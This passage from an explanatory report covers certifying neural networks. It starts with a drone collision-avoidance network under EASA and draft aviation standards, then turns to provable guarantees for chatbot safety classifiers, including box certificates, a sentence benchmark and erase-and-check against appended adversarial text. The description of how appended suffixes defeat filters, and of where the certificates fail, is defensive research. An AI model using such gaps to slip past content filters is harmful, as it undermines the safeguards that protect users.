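The guarantee is only that the system gives the same advisories as the table, so its safety depends on whether those advisories prevent collisions. If the table gave "clear of conflict" in every situation, a safety net would reproduce it perfectly and the aircraft would never turn. Pagetti describes the intended function of the whole system as keeping the intruder outside a protected area around the drone. In the terms of the previous section, agreement with the table is interface conformance, and keeping the intruder out is system conformance.

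The table's scores come from a model of an encounter, and a real encounter may differ from it. In the simplified horizontal system, two aircraft flying straight at each other close at 400 feet per second, so an intruder at 3,000 feet is 7.5 seconds away. At 1,200 knots, the highest closing speed in the official standard, it is about 1.5 seconds away, and an advisory that leaves enough time in the first case could come too late. The sensors may also be wrong about the intruder's position, or the intruder may turn towards the drone after the system gives its advisory.

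Pilots can add another delay. Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot will check whether an advisory is safe before following it. If the check takes 5 of the 7.5 seconds, 2.5 seconds are left for the turn.

To check whether a network's advisories are safe, researchers must combine them with a model of how the aircraft move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyzes networks that give vertical advisories this way, for an intruder in level flight. For the network that takes over after an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the analysis found 49,428 input regions with unsafe advisories, the first within about two and a half minutes.

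That result is about the networks and does not show whether the table has the same faults. A safety net would preserve any faults the table shares and correct the others at the grid points. Damour and colleagues recognised that agreement with a standardised table might not be enough evidence, so they also compared the network-based and table-based designs in simulated encounters.

### What European guidance asks for

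The main European guidance is EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It isn't binding, but EASA already uses it to set conditions for individual applications, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

The guidance divides learning assurance, EASA's approach to evidence about data and training, into numbered objectives. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets several of them because of how it is built:

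| Objective | What the developer must provide | What a safety net offers |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the network does on new inputs | No errors at any grid point, and no other inputs reach the network |
| LM-10 and IMP-11 | A check of the trained and installed networks against their requirements | A comparison with the table at every grid point |
| LM-12 and LM-13 | Evidence of stable and robust behaviour throughout the operating domain, including rare and adverse conditions | The same comparison, which includes the rare cases on the grid |
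| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Confirmation that the checks are complete | An exact count of the entries checked |

The argument is strongest for LM-10, because the requirement is the table itself and the comparison covers every entry. It is also strong for LM-04, because statistical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful, and a complete comparison doesn't need an estimate.

The case for LM-13 is weaker. An intruder may be further away or faster than anything in the table. The program can detect this by checking whether each measurement falls within the table's range, but some other part of the aircraft then has to deal with it. The mapping is also the researchers' own, and EASA would have to accept it for a particular aircraft. This may be difficult because the guidance expects developers to test a network on independent data, whereas a safety net deliberately uses the same table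 for training and testing.

Other demands fall outside the comparison. Developers have to record data for investigating accidents, show that users can play their part safely, and give them understandable information about how the system produces its results. A safety net returns "strong left" without a reason, so it doesn't meet the last demand on its own.

The largest obstacle may be how serious a failure would be. Aviation standards assign each component a development assurance level, with A for the most critical. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic. A network that issues these advisories could therefore well fall into one of the excluded levels, even if it agrees perfectly with the table.

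The FAA has started with individual projects instead. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. This network also replaces an existing calculation, but it is a level D function and pilots can ignore its suggestions.

EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June and accepted comments until August 12. It extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and more highly automated operations. According to Christensen and colleagues, it also splits LM-04 into a limit that the developer sets in advance and a check after training. A safety net passes the later check, but setting a useful limit in advance remains difficult for large networks.

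### The aviation standard is still a draft

Aircraft developers usually show compliance by following an agreed industry standard. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing one for machine learning, currently named ED-324/ARP6983, with one number from each organisation. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983.

As of December 2026, it is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of December 31, 2026.

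Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that it will also be limited to models that learned from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. A safety net for collision avoidance meets both of those conditions but might need level A or B.

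Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) tried to apply the draft standard to ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. They set out a full argument for certifying the combination of networks and stored table entries, but warn that parts of it may have to change to fit the final standard.

### A network or a system in use

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes how to use formal methods to check whether a neural network is robust over a defined set of inputs, with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result as the outcome. The EU AI Act covers an AI system and its use. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) explains that a system counts as high-risk because of specified uses that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system must pass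 a conformity assessment before it enters the market, and its developer must provide for human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation, as Levy and Perl describe. The same collision-avoidance network could therefore have the same robustness proof in a video game and in a drone but face very different legal requirements. For aviation, the Act works through an amendment to the EU's main aviation safety law, and EASA (2026) reports that it proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A robustness proof could be part of the evidence under those rules, but it wouldn't show that a pilot has enough time and information to overrule a bad advisory.

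## Classifiers that screen text for harmful content

Engineers can compare a collision-avoidance network with a complete table, but no such table exists for a classifier that reads messages to a chatbot and passes or blocks each one. People can usually recognise a harmful message, just as they can usually recognise a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula that defines either.

One way around this is to let another program define harm. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, counts a response as toxic if the classifier Detoxify gives any opening part of it a score of at least 0.5. Detoxify always gives the same text the same score, so a program can decide exactly whether a response breaks the rule. But the rule inherits Detoxify's mistakes, just as rules that use the specification networks of Xie and colleagues inherit those networks' mistakes. A filter that used Detoxify in the same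 way would therefore satisfy the rule perfectly, however many harmful texts it missed.

Local robustness is also hard to transfer from images to text, because a tiny change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) automatically reworded medical queries to see whether a classifier's verdict stayed the same. They had to leave out negation because it could turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

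### A region around known harmful texts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define harm by example. In the classifiers they study, a language model turns the whole message into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the message if the score is above a threshold τ. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar representations, so the researchers draw a region around the representations of known harmful texts and try to prove that the final layer scores every point in it above τ.

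The final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, plus a constant b, and converts the result z into a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A larger sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in a region is at the point with the lowest sum. If the region is a box, meaning each number has its own range, that point takes the lower end of the range wherever the weight is positive and the upper end wherever the weight is negative.

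Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and there is no constant. The box runs from 1 to 2 for the first number and from 0 to 1 for the second. The lowest weighted sum in the box is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, at the point (1, 1), which gives a score of about 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks every point in the box, so the region is certified. At a threshold of 0.8, the region is not certified, because the classifier would let (1, 1) pass.

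The calculation is exact and needs only one step per number, whereas bound propagation through a whole language model gives ranges too wide to be useful. However, the proof covers only the final layer. It guarantees that the classifier blocks any text whose representation falls inside the region, but not that a new harmful text's representation will fall there.

Whether a region passes also depends on its shape. Suppose the box above came from just two harmful texts, at (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their sums are 2 and 3, so they score 0.88 and 0.95, and the classifier blocks both even at a threshold of 0.8. The certificate failed because of the corner (1, 1), where there is no text. A narrow box tilted along the line between the two texts would exclude that corner, so its lowest score would be close to 0.88 and it would pass. Kezins and colleagues tilt their boxes this way and rotate the weights to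 match, so the scores stay the same.

### No box passed

Kezins and colleagues trained and tested three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted only toxic language as harmful and built the regions from 10,000 texts in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of similar texts. Every attempt failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds tested.

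The classifiers gave some of the 10,000 texts scores far below the thresholds. The lowest were 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2. A box that encloses all 10,000 texts can't pass if the classifier lets one of them through, so the proofs would have failed even if the box had no empty corner like the one in the example. Running the classifier on the texts would have been enough to show that the single box would fail, without any proof.

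The result is still a reason to be cautious about small tests. In a separate evaluation, the Llama classifier blocked all 100 harmful texts at its threshold. By the zero-failure formula, 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and even that bound is too optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same texts.

The counterexamples do little to help an engineer fix the classifier. Each one is a point in the space of representations and cannot be turned back into a message that someone could read or add to the training data.

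### Estimating how much of the region passes

Since no box passed, the researchers also calculated a softer measure, which they call certified coverage. They fit one or more bell-shaped distributions to the representations of the harmful texts and calculate how much of the fitted distribution the classifier would block. A score is above τ exactly when the sum z is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so

coverage = probability that z > ln(τ/(1 − τ))

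Suppose the sums for harmful texts follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 then raises the required sum from 0 to 1.39 and lowers coverage from 97.7% to 73%.

The researchers used two thresholds for each classifier, one that best balances catching harmful texts with passing harmless ones and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in the evaluation. The two thresholds are the same for Llama. The last two columns follow from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report for 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

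| Classifier | Threshold | Certified coverage | Harmful texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100% when the threshold drops, but the classifier then blocks 59 harmless texts instead of 6. At the balanced threshold, GPT-2 has higher coverage than Llama, although Llama performs much better on both harmful and harmless texts, so someone choosing between them by coverage alone would pick the worse classifier.

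"Certified" is also a strong word for these figures, because they depend on how well the fitted distribution matches real harmful texts, and the match looks poor. If Llama missed 20% of such texts, the chance that it would block 100 out of 100 would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion, so either the fit is bad or the 100 texts were unusually easy. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simpler distribution that ignores correlations between the numbers in a representation. BERT's 100% can't be literally true, because at least one of the texts used to fit the distribution scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. It is a rounded estimate and doesn't rule out individual failures as a certified box would.

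### The sentence benchmark in the verification competition

The 2026 verification competition included safeNLP, a set of text problems that Casadio and three colleagues proposed. It uses many small regions instead of one large one. To build each region, the designers took a sentence, generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and used a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert them all into lists of 30 numbers, called embeddings. The region is the smallest box around the variants' embeddings, and the classifier must label every point in it "positive".

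The two classifiers are small networks with 128 hidden ReLU units each. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries. Neither detects harm directly, but their designers suggest that verified networks like these could screen messages before they reach a larger model.

The set has 1,080 regions with a limit of 20 seconds each, which totals the six hours the competition allows. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080. Both tools proved the rule in 418 cases (39%) and found a counterexample in the other 662. SuperSimple, which never splits a region, found all 662 counterexamples but proved the rule in only 161 of the 418 cases.

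Certification fails in most regions because the classifiers break the rule there, not because networks this small take too much computing power to check. This happens even though the designers trained the classifiers to resist changes within regions of this kind. The proofs cover the whole small network, not just its last layer, but they leave out Sentence-BERT, much as the proofs for the toxicity classifiers leave out the underlying language model.

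### Points without sentences, and sentences outside the region

Although every grid of pixel values is an image, some points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap and report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

This weakens both possible verdicts. A proof may mostly cover points that no message maps to. A counterexample may also be such a point, and then it doesn't reveal a real failure. Some of the benchmark's 662 counterexamples may be such points.

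A region that fits the sentences more closely would contain fewer empty points. The smallest region without dents or holes is the convex hull, but the number of steps needed to compute it can grow as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. Even for 10 sentences in 30 dimensions, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ steps. Researchers use boxes because they take little computation, although a 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners.

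Casadio and colleagues found that when they drew a region of fixed size around each sentence, smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. Boxes around reworded sentences were easier to verify than these fixed-size regions and contained more new sentences, partly because they were a better size and partly because their shape followed the meaning more closely.

The regions in the toxicity study also missed many harmful texts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside. For Llama, only 23% did, so even a successful proof would not have covered the rest. Using several smaller boxes raised the share to at most 28%.

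The researchers attribute this to how widely Llama's representations of harmful text are spread, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new text falls inside the box only if each of its coordinates is within the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. The chance of falling outside that range on any one coordinate is 2 in 9,901, but a Llama-3.1-8B representation has 4,096 coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would fall inside the box with probability (1 − 2/9901)⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 44%. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 coordinates, the same formula gives 86%, close to the 83% the researchers measured for GPT-2.

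The method also cannot certify anything about kinds of harm missing from the collected examples. A region built from hate speech gives no assurance about messages that encourage self-harm or expose private information. Collecting more examples would help, but the certificate would always depend on which examples were collected.

A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. GPT-2's box had a precision of only 56%, so it also contained many of the harmless texts. Proving that the classifier blocks the whole box would therefore also prove that it blocks those harmless texts.

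A box around a single sentence can have the same problem. One user message in the chatbot data asks whether the user is talking to a human. A language model reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If the reworded sentence falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. In *NLP Verification* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how often this happens alongside the share of regions verified. Measuring it requires someone to judge which sentences mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning has no precise definition either.

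### A guarantee about added text

An older certificate avoids embeddings and works on the text itself. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting*, wanted to guarantee that a classifier which blocks a harmful request will still block it after someone adds text to the end. Their procedure, called erase-and-check, puts a wrapper around an ordinary safety filter:

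1. Run the filter on the whole message.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the message if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a 12-token request, and someone adds 5 tokens to it. With d = 20, the procedure removes one token at a time, and after five removals it recovers the original request, which the filter flags. This works for any added text of up to 20 tokens, so nobody has to list the possible additions or predict which words an attacker will choose.

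The guarantee is therefore conditional. If the filter flags a text, the procedure blocks every extension of that text up to the length limit. The proof doesn't address whether the filter was right to flag it. If the filter flags a harmless question by mistake, the procedure is still guaranteed to block every extension of that question up to the limit.

The procedure may even create new mistakes. "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" is harmless, but the filter might flag the version that ends after "neighbour", and the procedure would then block the whole question. More checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check independently had a 0.3% chance of flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would block about 6% of harmless texts.

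Kumar and colleagues tested this with 520 harmful requests from a public collection and 520 harmless ones written by ChatGPT. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 tokens, the certified accuracy on harmful requests was 92%, and the procedure passed 94% of the harmless ones. With a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, the figures were 100% and 98% on the requests kept for testing. The researchers had trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless requests so that it would recognise those as harmless too.

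The 92% certified accuracy combines a test result with a proof. In the test, Llama 2 flagged 92% of the original harmful requests, and the proof extends this result to the same requests with any permitted addition. The certificate doesn't cover the other 8%, which the filter missed. The result also doesn't extend to other requests. If the filter flagged 70% of a different collection, its certified accuracy there would be 70%.

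Erase-and-check deliberately offers guarantees only for harmful messages. Randomised smoothing, a more general method, takes a majority vote among altered versions of an input. If up to 20 tokens are removed, the vote can guarantee the verdict for at most 10 added tokens, because more than half of the versions must be flagged. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version, so it cannot guarantee that a harmless message will pass. Kumar and colleagues consider this acceptable because users have little reason to make their own harmless messages look harmful.

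*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) later described such certificates as promising in theory but computationally demanding, with guarantees that hold only up to a fixed length. If the certificate covers only text added at the end, the number of checks grows in proportion to that limit. A version that covers extra tokens anywhere in the message has to try every combination of removals up to the limit, which means 1,351 checks for a 20-token message and a limit of 3.

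### A classifier that blocks everything

All of these certificates reward blocking, and a classifier that blocks every message would get a perfect result on each of them:

- **Boxes around harmful texts.** If all the weights in the final layer are 0 and the constant is 5, every text scores 0.993. Every box passes at any threshold below that.
- **Certified coverage.** The same classifier blocks the whole fitted distribution, so its coverage is 100%.
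- **The sentence benchmark.** Each rule requires the label "positive", so a network that always returns it satisfies all 1,080.
- **Erase-and-check.** A filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100%.

As with a classifier that always abstains, the remedy is to also require that a minimum share of harmless messages pass. Kumar and colleagues measured that share, but only by testing on 520 harmless requests, so how well their figure holds in practice depends on whether those requests resemble what people really write.

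The box method could in principle provide a proof for harmless texts too. One would draw a second box around known harmless texts and calculate the highest score in it instead of the lowest. If that score is no higher than the threshold, every point in the box passes. But no classifier can satisfy both requirements if the two boxes overlap, and for GPT-2 they would, because the box around the harmful texts already contains harmless ones.
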